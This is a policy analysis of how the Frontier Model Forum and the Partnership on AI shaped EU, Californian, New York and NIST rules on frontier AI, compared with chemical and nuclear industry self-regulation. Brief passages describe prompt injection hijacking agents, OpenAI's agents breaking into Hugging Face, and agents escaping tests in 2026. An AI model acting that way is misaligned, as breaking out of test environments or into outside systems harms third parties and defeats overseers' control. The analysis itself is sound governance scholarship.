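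Others also promoted the vocabulary. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the chairs of the safety chapter describe themselves as independent experts whom the Commission appointed to lead the drafting. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) recounts that Markus Anderljung, one of the vice-chairs, and his co-authors had defined frontier AI models in a July 2023 paper, 20 days before the Forum's launch. GovAI, a research institute on AI governance, urged NIST to include capability thresholds and safety frameworks in its guidance, and cited the Seoul commitments as its model. A link between the Forum's briefs and the code is therefore possible but undocumented. The Forum's members may have had more influence as individual companies, since AI developers took part in the consultation on the code.

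The code is much more demanding than the Forum's briefs. Companies that sign it must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have already reached. They must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework within five business days of confirming it, and assess the framework at least every 12 months, including any failures to follow it. The Forum has not recommended that governments impose such duties.

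*Artificial intelligence models*, a California Legislature analysis of SB 53, names three advocacy groups as the bill's sources, rather than the Forum or the Partnership. They are Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The law does share the term "frontier AI framework" with the Forum, which was using it by June 2025, before the amendments of 5 September that created the present Act. But this is weak evidence that the drafters borrowed the term from the Forum, because the phrase is short and "frontier AI" was already in general use.

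Lawmakers defined frontier models by a fixed amount of computing power, which is easy to measure. They did not adopt the Forum's definition, which changes as models improve and is harder to apply. Both states set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and reserve the heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A small company with an exceptionally capable model could meet the Forum's definition and escape most of these duties.

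### What NIST took from each body

The best-documented link is from the Partnership to NIST. The Partnership published its guidance on dividing responsibility for openly released models in July 2024, the same month NIST released its first draft on misuse. The second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), adds a list of responsibilities for hosting platforms, adapters, application developers and several other groups. An endnote cites the Partnership's guidance and two research papers on who these other groups are.

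The Partnership's text clearly came first, and NIST's staff credited it, which is stronger evidence of influence than similar wording. The draft also cites the paper that introduced the AI Incident Database, which began at the Partnership. But the guidelines are voluntary, and a citation in them does not show that any developer changed its practices.

In *FMF Comment on NIST Dual Use Report 800-1* (2024), the Frontier Model Forum asked NIST to say whether its advice amounted to a "marginal risk" approach. In the first draft, NIST had told developers to compare a model with other available tools but had not used the term. The second draft uses it in the section on scope, and so applies it to the whole document. This met the Forum's request and arguably went further, though NIST did not credit the Forum.

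But NIST credits the idea to another US agency and to a research paper by Kapoor and colleagues, which appeared in March 2024, before the Forum's first brief on evaluations. None of the draft's 111 endnotes cites the Forum. The AI Alliance, a group that IBM and Meta launched to promote open AI development, also says NIST adopted many of its recommendations, and the Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed several changes in line with its feedback. The Forum probably added to the pressure to include the term, but it is not known whether NIST would have left it out otherwise.

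The Forum also asked NIST to specify in the guidance what counts as relevant expertise, and gave the example of biologists with laboratory experience. NIST gave a broader answer in the second draft's biological appendix, which also lists experts in law enforcement, national security and biodefence. These people may know more than a virologist about what a criminal would try.

NIST may also have influenced the Forum. In its January 2025 draft, NIST advised companies to publicly share information about detecting cyber misuse where possible, and to keep the more sensitive parts within smaller trusted groups. Two months later the Forum published its disclosure tiers for biology, which follow a similar principle. In *FMF Comment on US AISI RFI* (2024), the Forum had said that government safety institutes were well placed to help set norms for such disclosure. The two organisations were working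 on the same problem at the same time, so publication dates alone cannot show who influenced whom.

#### The Partnership's work on documentation

There is less evidence that the Partnership influenced official rules on documenting models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies that sign the EU code's transparency chapter fill in a standard Model Documentation Form, which covers licensing, technical specifications, uses and datasets. The Partnership's "key ingredient list" of October 2023 already covered a model's design and training data. But the form exists to meet duties in the AI Act itself, and model cards were established before either text.

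The Partnership on AI tried to influence the code after the first draft. Its *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines* advised the AI Office to make its guidance easy to revise, tailor it to the type of model and release, and cover companies other than the original developer. The final safety chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models, although it encourages them to cooperate with companies that adapt or build on those models. The transparency chapter exempts free, open-source models that pose no systemic risk. This fits the advice on tailoring, but legislators had already put that exemption in the Act.

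The Partnership also compared the documentation requirements in eight policy frameworks and recommended ways to make them more compatible. This could help companies that have to satisfy several governments, but the Partnership was partly passing governments' own ideas back to them. In September 2025, NIST proposed templates for documenting datasets and models in its *Extended Outline* (2025), and asked reviewers which parts should be required. The Partnership had begun work on the same problem with ABOUT ML in 2019. That work may have influenced NIST, but the shared subject is weak evidence of this because so many others were also working on it.

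### What the Forum has asked governments for

The table lists the main requests the Forum has made in its submissions about official rules, sorted by their likely effect on its members. When a request concerns voluntary guidance, "tighter" means only that the guidance would recommend more.

| Date and recipient | Request | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024, NIST | Specify which outside experts developers should consult | Slightly tighter |
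| September 2024, NIST | Distinguish models from systems, and consider testing both | Slightly tighter |
| September 2024, NIST | Refer explicitly to marginal risk | Looser |
| September 2024, NIST | Put more emphasis on the dangers of publishing test details | Looser |
| March 2025, White House | Fund measurement research and continue voluntary government testing | No new duty |
| September 2025, NIST | Write separate guidance for advanced general-purpose AI | Mixed |
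| March 2026, CAISI | Support research and guidance on the security of agents | No new duty |
| May 2026, NIST workshop | Avoid reporting deadlines too short for thorough analysis | Looser |
| June 2026, Congress | Clarify antitrust and export-control limits on sharing, and when information given to agencies could become public | Probably looser |

None of these submissions proposes a binding duty on the Forum's members. Many of them responded to NIST's questions about voluntary guidance, where such a proposal would have been out of place, but the White House and the congressional subcommittee had asked much broader questions. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response* (2025) to the White House supported voluntary testing by government experts before and after a model's release, but did not propose making it compulsory.

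The request for separate guidance could have the largest effect. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) argued that a general testing standard would not suit frontier models. The possible inputs, outputs and risks of a program that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays are fairly well understood, but nobody can list in advance everything a general-purpose model might do. The Forum therefore proposed an appendix on advanced AI and offered its four technical reports of 2025 as a source.

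The technical argument is sound, and the appendix could recommend more thorough tests than makers of simpler products would need. But if NIST copied the Forum's reports closely, it would make members' existing practice the official measure of good practice. NIST could avoid this by treating the reports as one source among several and adding firmer requirements, such as a minimum effort to draw out a model's abilities.

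The Frontier Model Forum is more candid about its members' products in its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026). It calls prompt injection, where hidden instructions in a web page or document take control of an agent, "a currently unsolved weakness". The Forum asked CAISI for repeatable ways to measure how well agents resist such attacks, and asked NIST to consider supporting tests in highly realistic settings. Better public tests would make it harder for a company to exaggerate its product's security, though the request would not oblige anyone to use them.

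The Frontier Model Forum's warning about reporting deadlines has more immediate consequences. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger, and New York gives them 72 hours. At the May workshop, the Forum did not say which deadlines it considered too short. Early reports can be wrong. OpenAI, for example, took nine days to connect its own agents with the attack on Hugging Face. But a company can send a short first notice and correct it later, which would warn the authorities without forcing the company to guess at causes.

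### Whether early definitions become fixed

Once a term is in law, many people have reasons to keep it. Companies write their policies to fit the definition, auditors build checklists around it, and regulators compare one year's reports with the next. If researchers find a better definition, everyone has to redo this work, and old results may no longer be comparable with new ones. A mediocre definition can therefore survive because it came first. This danger is growing because legislation increasingly uses companies' frameworks to hold them to account, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) observe in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

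Definitions also spread from one law to another. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that California's governor presented the Act as a blueprint for other states. New York amended its law within six months to adopt the same computing threshold and revenue test. In Europe, only GPT-4 exceeded the 10²⁵ threshold in March 2023, but by June 2025 Epoch AI had counted 33 models from 12 developers above it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the EU's safety chapter may shape expectations worldwide, which would make its terms even harder to replace.

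Defenders of early definitions can reply that if every company used its own terms in the meantime, a regulator could not easily tell whether a framework lacked something important or merely called it something else. A rough common term lets outsiders compare frameworks and find the term's flaws. The Forum told NIST in 2024 that best practices would have to change as the science improved, and the Partnership gave the EU similar advice. There are also better-tested terms to borrow. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compares frontier safety frameworks with international risk management standards and looks for ways to use each to improve the other.

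But a body that is allowed to revise a text may not do so. The Forum has not issued second editions of its briefs, and the Partnership has let its deployment guidance go out of date. The EU code's 12-month assessments apply to each company's framework, not to the definitions in the code.

The term "frontier AI safety framework" is a useful test of both arguments because the Forum has already changed it. In April 2025 the Forum still called the policies by that name. Eight weeks later it dropped "safety" from the title of its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), which describes frameworks as ways to manage large-scale risks to public safety and national security. The US government removed "safety" from its own institute's name the same month, so the Forum may have been following a political trend.

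The Forum changed the name quickly and easily, as defenders of preliminary terms would expect, because no law depended on the old name and companies kept their own titles for their policies. Three months later, the new name was in California's bill. The Act will keep "frontier AI framework" until legislators amend it, even if the Forum renames the policies again.

Fixed terminology does little harm, and the European Commission's experts departed from it, writing of "systemic risk tiers" instead of capability thresholds. They also added duties that the companies had not set for themselves. But both Europe and California kept the basic design of 2023, in which each developer writes its own framework and proposes its own levels of unacceptable danger. Companies now have staff, documents and legal advice built around that design. Replacing it with thresholds set by a regulator would take new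 legislation in California and a substantial rewrite of the European code.

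## Whether membership protects reputations without changing conduct

California and the European Union let each developer write its own framework, so a lot still depends on whether companies keep their promises. Sceptics doubt that the Forum or the Partnership makes companies more likely to do so. They think a company can join, gain a reputation for caution and carry on as before.

### The incentive to join without complying

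Suppose membership brings a company a reputational benefit, R, and following the body's recommendations costs it c. R could include customers' trust, governments' greater willingness to listen and some protection after an accident, when the company can cite its membership as evidence that it was careful. A company that stays out gets 0, one that joins and complies gets R − c, and one that joins without complying gets R. If nobody checks or punishes members, joining without complying is the most profitable choice whenever c is greater than 0.

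Now suppose that the body catches a noncompliant member with probability p, and that a member who is caught loses L. Not complying is then worth R − pL on average, so a member does better by complying only if pL is greater than c. If the penalty is expulsion, the member loses R, and the condition becomes pR greater than c. The table gives an invented example in which R is 10 and c is 4.

| Arrangement | Value of complying | Average value of not complying |
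|---|---|---|
| No checks and no expulsion | 6 | 10 |
| Certain discovery, but no penalty | 6 | 10 |
| Expulsion, with a 20% chance of discovery | 6 | 8 |
| Expulsion, with a 60% chance of discovery | 6 | 4 |

In this example, the threat of expulsion works only if the body catches more than 40% of offenders. Deterrence requires both monitoring and consequences for the offenders it finds. Publicity can replace expulsion, because customers and governments can punish a company once they know what it has done.

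The calculation also changes if a practice benefits the company that adopts it. A developer that fixes a jailbreak protects its own product, so it may do so without supervision. The sceptics' argument is strongest for practices that mainly protect other people, such as delaying a profitable release. But there is a limit to how far a body can raise c through enforcement. If c is greater than R, a company will leave instead of complying, so a body funded by its members' fees has a reason to ask less of them.

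*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes two ways a voluntary programme can fail. Companies with poor records may join to hide them (adverse selection), and companies may make less effort once they have joined (moral hazard). The Frontier Model Forum's entry test offers some protection against adverse selection, since applicants have to show a record of safety work. It does little about moral hazard, because the Forum's published criteria include no later inspection and no procedure for expulsion.

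The Partnership on AI mostly relies on what companies report about themselves. In *Prioritizing Safety and Responsibility* (2023), the Partnership welcomed the companies' commitments to the White House and called for "mechanisms of accountability" to back them up. It proposed to develop these through collective action and shared protocols, and did not mention penalties.

Neither body could easily impose heavy penalties on its members. King and Lenox point out that antitrust rules often limit how far an industry association can punish members for breaking a collective agreement. If five large AI companies fined or boycotted a sixth, they would draw the attention of competition regulators.

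### Access Now's resignation from the Partnership

The best-known complaint from inside either body came from Access Now, an international digital rights organisation. According to its *Artificial intelligence*, Access Now joined the Partnership hoping to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms" for risks to human rights. It resigned in October 2020, after about a year.

In its resignation letter, Access Now said civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" in the Partnership. It had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or encouraged them to consult civil society systematically. It also said members disagreed so radically that the resulting publications were of little use to it. Access Now wanted some technologies banned outright, including facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, and had concluded that the Partnership would never take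 that position.

The Partnership's executive director at the time, Terah Lyons, replied that changing industry practice takes a long time and that the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years. VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020) reported her saying that corporate members had already made some "incremental choices" because they took part. Her examples included Facebook's and Microsoft's participation in a deepfake detection challenge that the Partnership oversaw. She also said that its work on fairness and transparency had influenced how companies handled these issues internally, but she would not name the companies. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership decided case by case where it could have the most effect.

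This reply is weak evidence of changed conduct. Joining a research challenge requires little of a large company and does not restrict its products, and outsiders cannot check the Partnership's influence on companies it will not name. But Access Now's letter is also limited evidence. It describes one organisation's experience over one year and gives no example of a company ignoring a particular recommendation. Access Now also wanted a ban, which would probably have brought it into conflict with the Partnership even if companies had followed every document the Partnership published.

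Amazon and Microsoft, both members of the Partnership, were among the best-known sellers of facial recognition technology. In June 2020, during mass protests in the United States, both announced that they would temporarily stop selling it to the police. The Partnership had published an educational resource on facial recognition that year but took no position on its use. The timing suggests that the protests were the main cause of the companies' decisions, though staff who had discussed the issue at the Partnership may have found the decision easier.

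Other critics of facial recognition stayed in the Partnership when Access Now left. VentureBeat named the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation as members that had led or supported bans on the technology. The ACLU was still on the Partnership's list of partners five years later. It probably stayed partly to influence later work, since someone from the ACLU sat on the steering committee for the guidance on foundation models. Its decision to stay does not refute Access Now's complaint, because an organisation can find a seat useful without believing that companies have reformed.

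### Responsible Care and the chemical industry

The chemical industry offers much better evidence, because US law requires factories to report their emissions of toxic chemicals. In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Public opinion of the whole industry was already falling, and the share of Americans who viewed it favourably dropped from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main US trade association launched the Responsible Care programme in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. This fits Jennifer Nash's observation that US trade associations have imposed environmental codes in industries that the public and government consider unsafe or untrustworthy.

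Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes told companies what to set up but not what to achieve. For example, one code required an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how large the reduction should be, so a company could in theory have complied by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's stated policy was to expel persistent offenders, but when King and Lenox wrote their study it had never expelled anyone for failing to meet the requirements.

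King and Lenox studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit in its part of the industry. Plants that emitted more counted as relatively dirty. They found that larger and better-known companies were more likely to join, as were companies with relatively dirty plants. This would be expected if companies joined for protection, but companies with poor records also had the most to learn.

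Members did not reduce their pollution faster than non-members. In some of the statistical models they improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. The safest conclusion is that the study found no sign of a benefit. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them seem dirtier at the start.

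The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half in those years. A member could therefore have truthfully reported a large reduction and credited Responsible Care for it, even though companies outside the programme were improving at least as fast. AI developers' reports on their own progress can mislead in the same way.

#### Protection for the whole industry

Responsible Care nevertheless seems to have protected the industry's reputation. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) examined 92 chemical accidents between 1980 and 2000 and, in a sample of 735 firms, measured how other companies' share prices moved over the next five days. Before Bhopal, an average accident reduced the share prices of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3%. After Bhopal the loss rose to about 1.1%, and it became negligible once Responsible Care began.

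The improvement came mainly when the company that had the accident was a member. Barnett and King suggest that the programme's outreach explains this, since members gave thousands of plant tours and helped each other respond to emergencies. People who already understood a plant's risks may have been less alarmed by an accident. They did not measure this communication directly, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. Together with the results on pollution, Barnett and King's study is the strongest evidence from any industry that a voluntary programme can protect reputations without making members cleaner than their competitors.

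Members' share prices were no better protected from other companies' accidents than non-members'. If a company gets the same protection by staying out, R is not a reward for joining, and a selfish company should let others run the programme. Yet companies joined and stayed. One explanation is that the largest firms have so much at stake in the industry's reputation that they will pay to protect it even if others benefit for free. This explanation fits the Forum well, since its six members are large enough to suffer from any general loss of trust in AI and pay very little to belong.

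#### Accidents, and outside certification

Responsible Care may have done better on accidents than on pollution. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied accidents at 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. Their main estimate is that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. When they compared members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, a reduction of roughly 15% from the same baseline.

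The larger figure depends on the assumption that regulatory pressure over pollution affected accidents only by making firms more likely to join. This is questionable, because a firm under such pressure might also take more care with its equipment. But even the smaller estimate is a real gain, and it counts against the view that voluntary programmes never change conduct.

The difference between accidents and pollution makes sense if companies follow advice that also protects them. Barnett and King found that an accident cost the responsible company about 1% of its share value on average, and considerably more if an employee died. Routine emissions mostly harm neighbours. If AI companies behave similarly, the Forum should have the most influence on problems that hurt its members directly, such as jailbreaks, stolen models and unauthorised copying, and the least on decisions to delay a product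 or publish an embarrassing test result.

Critics had long asked for outside checks, and Responsible Care made certification by a third party compulsory from 2005. The results were disappointing:

| Study | Sample | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 3,606 facilities, 1987–1996 | Toxic emissions before certification | Members improved no faster than non-members |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 2,963 plants, 1988–2001 | Accidents before certification | Members had fewer accidents |
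| Vidovic and colleagues | 821 plants, 1996–2010 | Effect of certification on emissions | No discernible effect on average |
| Li and colleagues | 1,136 facilities, 1996–2010 | Effect of certification on accidents | No significant effect |

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared participating plants with other chemical plants before and after the introduction of third-party certification. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) used a similar comparison. Both studies accounted for companies having chosen whether to join. They examined different outcomes, and neither found a clear effect from the reform that seemed most likely to help. A result that is not statistically significant does not rule out a small benefit, especially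 for accidents, which are rare.

The reason may be that an auditor can only check what the rules require. If a code requires a company to have a waste reduction programme, the auditor can confirm that one exists, and the company can pass without emitting any less. In the earlier calculation, certification raises p, but this changes little if compliance was already cheap. Even before certification, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), in the Duke Chronicle, reported one of the study's researchers as saying that taking part in Responsible Care cost companies little. An outside audit of a frontier safety framework would have the same weakness if the developer had set its thresholds so high that no current model could reach them.

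### Inspection and shared danger in nuclear power

The US nuclear industry set up a much stricter body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), after a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in 1979. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* gives self-regulation much of the credit for the changes that followed in safety standards, operations and management at American plants. INPO's founding chairman said that each company with a licence was "a hostage of each other licensee", since an accident at the worst plant could have closed even the best one.

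INPO inspects its members instead of relying on their reports. Around 2010, it inspected 104 reactors at 66 sites every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. Each inspection team has about 20 people. INPO reports its findings to the company and grades every plant at a conference of the utilities' chief executives, as Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* explains. A chief executive whose plant gets a poor grade therefore has to face the heads of the other companies that the plant endangers.

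James Ellis of INPO lists numerical grades, follow-up actions, industry pressure, insurance rates and confidentiality among the reasons INPO works. The public does not see the grades, but a bad one can still cost a company money and embarrass its chief executive in front of the people whose opinion matters most to him. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* adds that the utilities helped write INPO's performance criteria and then committed to meeting them.

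INPO can turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government agency that supervises the plants. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO had twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. INPO had rarely needed to involve the NRC, but the possibility gave its private criticism far more force.

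The evidence for INPO is weaker than the evidence on Responsible Care in one respect, because INPO covered the whole American nuclear industry, which left no non-member plants to compare with its members, and the NRC supervised the same plants throughout. Some critics also thought the industry and the NRC were both failing. The Project on Government Oversight, in *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who* (1999), found that major safety problems had gone unresolved for years and concluded that "the nuclear industry cannot be trusted to regulate itself". If the NRC was as weak as the group believed, INPO had less support than Rees supposed.

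After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a US national commission held up INPO as a model for the oil industry. It argued that an industry's reputation ultimately depends on "its lowest-performing members", as quoted in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*. This applies to AI companies too, but they mostly lack the other conditions that made INPO effective.

| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | The Forum | The Partnership |
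|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 130 to 160 chemical firms | 26 utilities in about 2010 | Six developers | More than 140 organisations |
| Checks on conduct | Self-assessment | Regular inspection by teams that include peers | Evidence when a company applies | Reports by the companies |
| Consequences of poor conduct | Expulsion on paper, but never used | Grades, peer pressure, insurance costs and referral to the regulator | None in the membership criteria | None for supporters of its synthetic media framework |
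| Data for outsiders | Compulsory emissions reports | Grades are confidential, but the regulator inspects | Whatever members publish | Case studies and field-wide reports |
| Competition between members | Strong | Limited by regulation | Strong | Strong among developers |

The Forum resembles INPO in its small size and its focus on severe accidents. In a group of six, members can notice who contributes little, and each has a large stake in the result. But the Forum's checks are closer to those of Responsible Care before certification, and its members compete far more fiercely than nuclear utilities did. The Partnership has even more in common with Responsible Care, because its membership is large and varied and it depends on companies' own accounts of their conduct. Its civil society members could provide the outside scrutiny that Responsible Care lacked, but only if companies gave them enough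 information to judge that conduct for themselves.

AI companies share less danger than nuclear utilities, though probably more than their rivalry suggests. Barnett and King cite earlier research showing that when one drug company recalled a product, its rivals' shares fell by 1%, and that General Motors lost more from recalls by Ford and Chrysler than Ford and Chrysler did. Buyers and regulators seem to have treated one company's failure as evidence about the whole industry. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records for similar incidents, which suggests that it saw the danger as shared.

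The nuclear companies also needed the government's permission to operate. The new frontier laws in California and New York do not require a developer to get a licence before training a model. A closer equivalent to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would be a regulator that could inspect a developer and stop a release. Without such a regulator, the Forum could threaten an uncooperative member with little more than bad publicity, which would also harm the Forum.

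### Members' retreats from their commitments

The Forum faced a practical test of this kind in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause even if its competitors carried on. This mattered more than an ordinary policy change because Anthropic's framework had been the first. By June, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped their commitments to pause.

A pause is one of the most expensive safety measures a company can promise, and much of the benefit goes to other people. A pause also protects the public less if competitors soon release equally dangerous models. A company willing to pause alongside its five main rivals might therefore refuse to pause alone. This makes a shared commitment more attractive than six separate ones, and a body whose members are those six companies would be a natural place to negotiate it. However, an agreement between competitors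 to delay their products would raise a serious antitrust question, even if its purpose was safety.

Under its published rules, the Forum had no clear grounds for punishing Anthropic. It asks applicants for evidence that their safety reviews can delay or suspend a deployment. A developer can drop a promise to stop training and still have such reviews, so Anthropic would probably have passed even if the Forum had repeated its admission test every year.

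The Forum's structure would have made a sanction unlikely in any case. Four of the six companies on its board had weakened their own commitments by the summer, so their directors could hardly have condemned Anthropic without inviting questions about their own companies. INPO's members also oversee the body that inspects them, but INPO can rely on inspectors' findings and a regulator, while the Forum's directors would have had to judge a competitor without either.

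It is not known whether the Forum discussed the change with Anthropic in private. Anthropic was still a member in June, when the Forum's director named it as one of its six members in testimony to Congress. Membership therefore did not depend on keeping the promise.

The retreats do not quite show that the companies wanted only a good reputation. A company that wanted nothing else could more easily have kept the promise in its published framework and quietly ignored it when the time came, because removing a promise in public invites criticism. A company that has dropped its commitment may still pause, but the public and other developers can no longer count on it to do so, and the decision will depend on the company's judgement under commercial pressure.

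### The defence that the Forum is a convener

The best defence of the Forum against criticism that it failed to punish Anthropic is that it never claimed to enforce rules. None of its three mandates involves enforcement, and its annual report accordingly measures progress by listing publications, research grants and the information-sharing agreement.

Keeping the two jobs apart has practical benefits. Engineers may speak less freely about a failed test if listeners can use what they say against their company. Strict enforcement can also drive members away. Barnett and King note that weak enforcement may be necessary to attract companies to a programme, although the programme may also need to look strict to be credible. If the Forum expelled Meta, for example, it would lose its main means of influencing Meta's engineers, and Meta could still build its models.

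INPO weakens this defence, since it both convenes and inspects. It helps plants learn from each other and grades them, keeping the grades confidential so that companies can be candid. The Forum could try something similar without imposing fines. Once a year, outside evaluators could check whether each member had followed its own framework and report a grade to all six chief executives. Using outsiders would keep one company's secrets from another's staff. Sending the grades to chief executives would put more pressure on companies than a discussion among the policy specialists who now make up most of the board.

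Responsible Care became stricter after studies suggested that it had not reduced members' pollution. Its leadership changed, and it reportedly disciplined some members for lax behaviour. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King identifies several features of programmes that work: pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation, clear and impartial evaluation, and a forum where members can agree on new rules. The Forum already provides the last of these. Some of its members now work with outside evaluators, and three reportedly plan a separate body with stronger powers, so the features the Forum lacks may develop outside it.

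But the defence succeeds only if people judge membership by the same modest standard. If the Forum exists to hold meetings, fund research and pass on warnings, membership shows only that a company takes part in those activities. The Forum encourages people to read more into membership by requiring a "track record of safety" from every applicant. It could easily correct this impression by stating on its membership page that it does not check whether members keep their safety commitments after they join.

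## Whether the largest members gain most

Besides improving its reputation, a company that helps write these bodies' guidance can try to make its own practices the standard and leave rivals to pay for catching up. The charge that large firms do this combines three claims: that they write the texts, that the texts suit them, and that smaller developers or open-weight developers (who let anyone download their models) suffer as a result. Large firms clearly write most of the Forum's texts, but there is much less evidence that these texts have harmed anyone.

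### Who writes the guidance and whom it suits

The Forum's members supply most of its expertise and all of its directors, and its admission rules preserve this arrangement. A university, or a start-up that builds on other companies' models, cannot get a vote however much it knows about safety. Even a company that has just caught up technically may lack the safety record it needs to join. At the Partnership, company employees held eight of the 15 places in the group that worked on the deployment guidance, but the group's other members could object to the guidance.

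Guidance that suits the companies that helped write it is likely to make few demands they would rather avoid. The Forum makes few such demands. Its biological threshold resembled wording that all six members had already published, and it recommends outside assessments only "where appropriate". The Partnership makes more, such as living wages for data workers and a written safety plan before training starts. Companies may have tolerated these demands because helping to draft the guidance did not commit them to following it.

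The Forum's texts suit some members better than others. Its advice on testing draws mainly on Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so Amazon, Meta and Microsoft probably had to change more to follow it. Those three are among the world's largest companies, which suggests that experience with dangerous models matters more than size. It would be more accurate to say that the leading laboratories gain most than that the largest members do.

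A good safety record does not remove the conflict of interest. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than a rival proposal, the FRONTIER Act, and could make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. This is one commentator's reading of a draft in which the Forum had no visible part. But Anthropic scores best in most comparisons of developers' safety practices, so if Hashim is right, even the most careful member may propose rules that favour its own business.

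### What testing costs a small developer

Safety tests cost roughly the same whoever runs them, so they take up a larger share of a small company's revenue. In a hypothetical case, a full set of biological and cyber evaluations costing $2 million would take 0.01% of revenue at a company with sales of $20 billion, but 10% at one with sales of $20 million. A rule that treats every developer alike can therefore still favour the largest.

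The Forum's sequence of assessments reduces this problem, since most models never need the expensive tests. But the cheapest step compares a developer's new model with one it has already evaluated. A company releasing its first model has nothing to compare it with. It could use another developer's published results, but companies score the same benchmark differently. A newcomer might therefore have to run an experiment where an established laboratory could rely on old test scores.

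Shared tests can make safety work cheaper for companies outside the Forum. Reflection AI, which is not a member, used part of a virology test that the Forum's fund had helped pay for. Without it, the company would have needed its own virologists or a less demanding test.

Neither body can make a start-up follow its guidance. The guidance could still become a burden if governments, insurers or large customers began to require it, but California and New York impose their heaviest duties only on developers with revenue above $500 million. A more concrete complaint so far is that developers outside the Forum cannot see the warnings that six of their largest competitors exchange through its private channel, even when a flaw affects everyone's models.

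### Open release

Both bodies' guidance is easier to follow for a company that keeps control of its model. The two technical safeguards common to all six Forum members' biological frameworks are refusal training and automated monitoring. Both work poorly once a model's weights are public, because users can train the refusals away and the developer cannot monitor other people's copies. If a regulator made both safeguards compulsory, a company selling access through its own website could comply much more easily than an open-weight developer.

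This difference has a good technical reason, because nobody can recall a dangerous model after thousands of people have downloaded it. A rule that burdens open release more can still be fair if the burden depends on the danger. Both bodies largely meet this condition. The Partnership has an open-release checklist for every type of model except frontier models, and the Forum's thresholds are based on a model's capabilities.

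Judging models by marginal risk may help open-weight developers that trail the leaders, since they may need fewer safeguards than the company that first reached the same capabilities. The Forum asked NIST in 2024 to refer to marginal risk, which would be an odd request if it were trying to drive out open-weight competitors, although its members could also use the argument for their own products.

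### The AI Alliance and Meta's two memberships

IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance in December 2023 to promote open AI development. Its more than 50 founding participants included Intel, Hugging Face, NASA and several universities, most of which could not have met the Forum's frontier test. The Alliance represented supporters of open models in policy debates, including NIST's consultation on misuse, so the Forum was not the only industry group advising governments on these questions.

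Meta nevertheless joined the Forum five months later. The two memberships are compatible, since a company can favour open release in general and still want shared tests and warnings about attacks. Joining also let Meta object if other members began to describe open release as inherently unsafe. Meta had also just promised in Seoul to publish a framework, so it would have benefited from access to companies that had already written one. The public record does not show which of these reasons mattered most.

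Meta's membership makes it harder to see the Forum as an alliance against open models. It may also have made the Forum's publications vaguer, because any strong statement on open release would have had to satisfy both Meta and companies that mostly sell access to closed models.

### The case for rules aimed at the largest developers

Defenders of the Forum can accept most of these points and still argue that it is right to focus on the largest developers. Severe dangers should appear first in the most capable models, which only a few companies can afford to train. A biosecurity rule designed around a start-up that adapts last year's models would miss the systems most likely to help someone make a weapon. The staff of the largest developers also see new failures first. The best-known cases of agents escaping from tests in 2026 involved OpenAI and Anthropic, which supports this argument.

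This is a strong argument for aiming rules at the largest developers, but a weaker one for letting them write the rules. Regulators can learn from a company's engineers without letting the company decide the rules. The leaders' advantage also fades as computing gets cheaper and others learn their methods, so a test designed for six rich companies may soon have to work for dozens of smaller ones that had no say in it. The Forum could reduce this problem by giving outsiders a real say in setting standards while sharing the most dangerous details only with the people who need them.

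### What antitrust law allows competitors to agree

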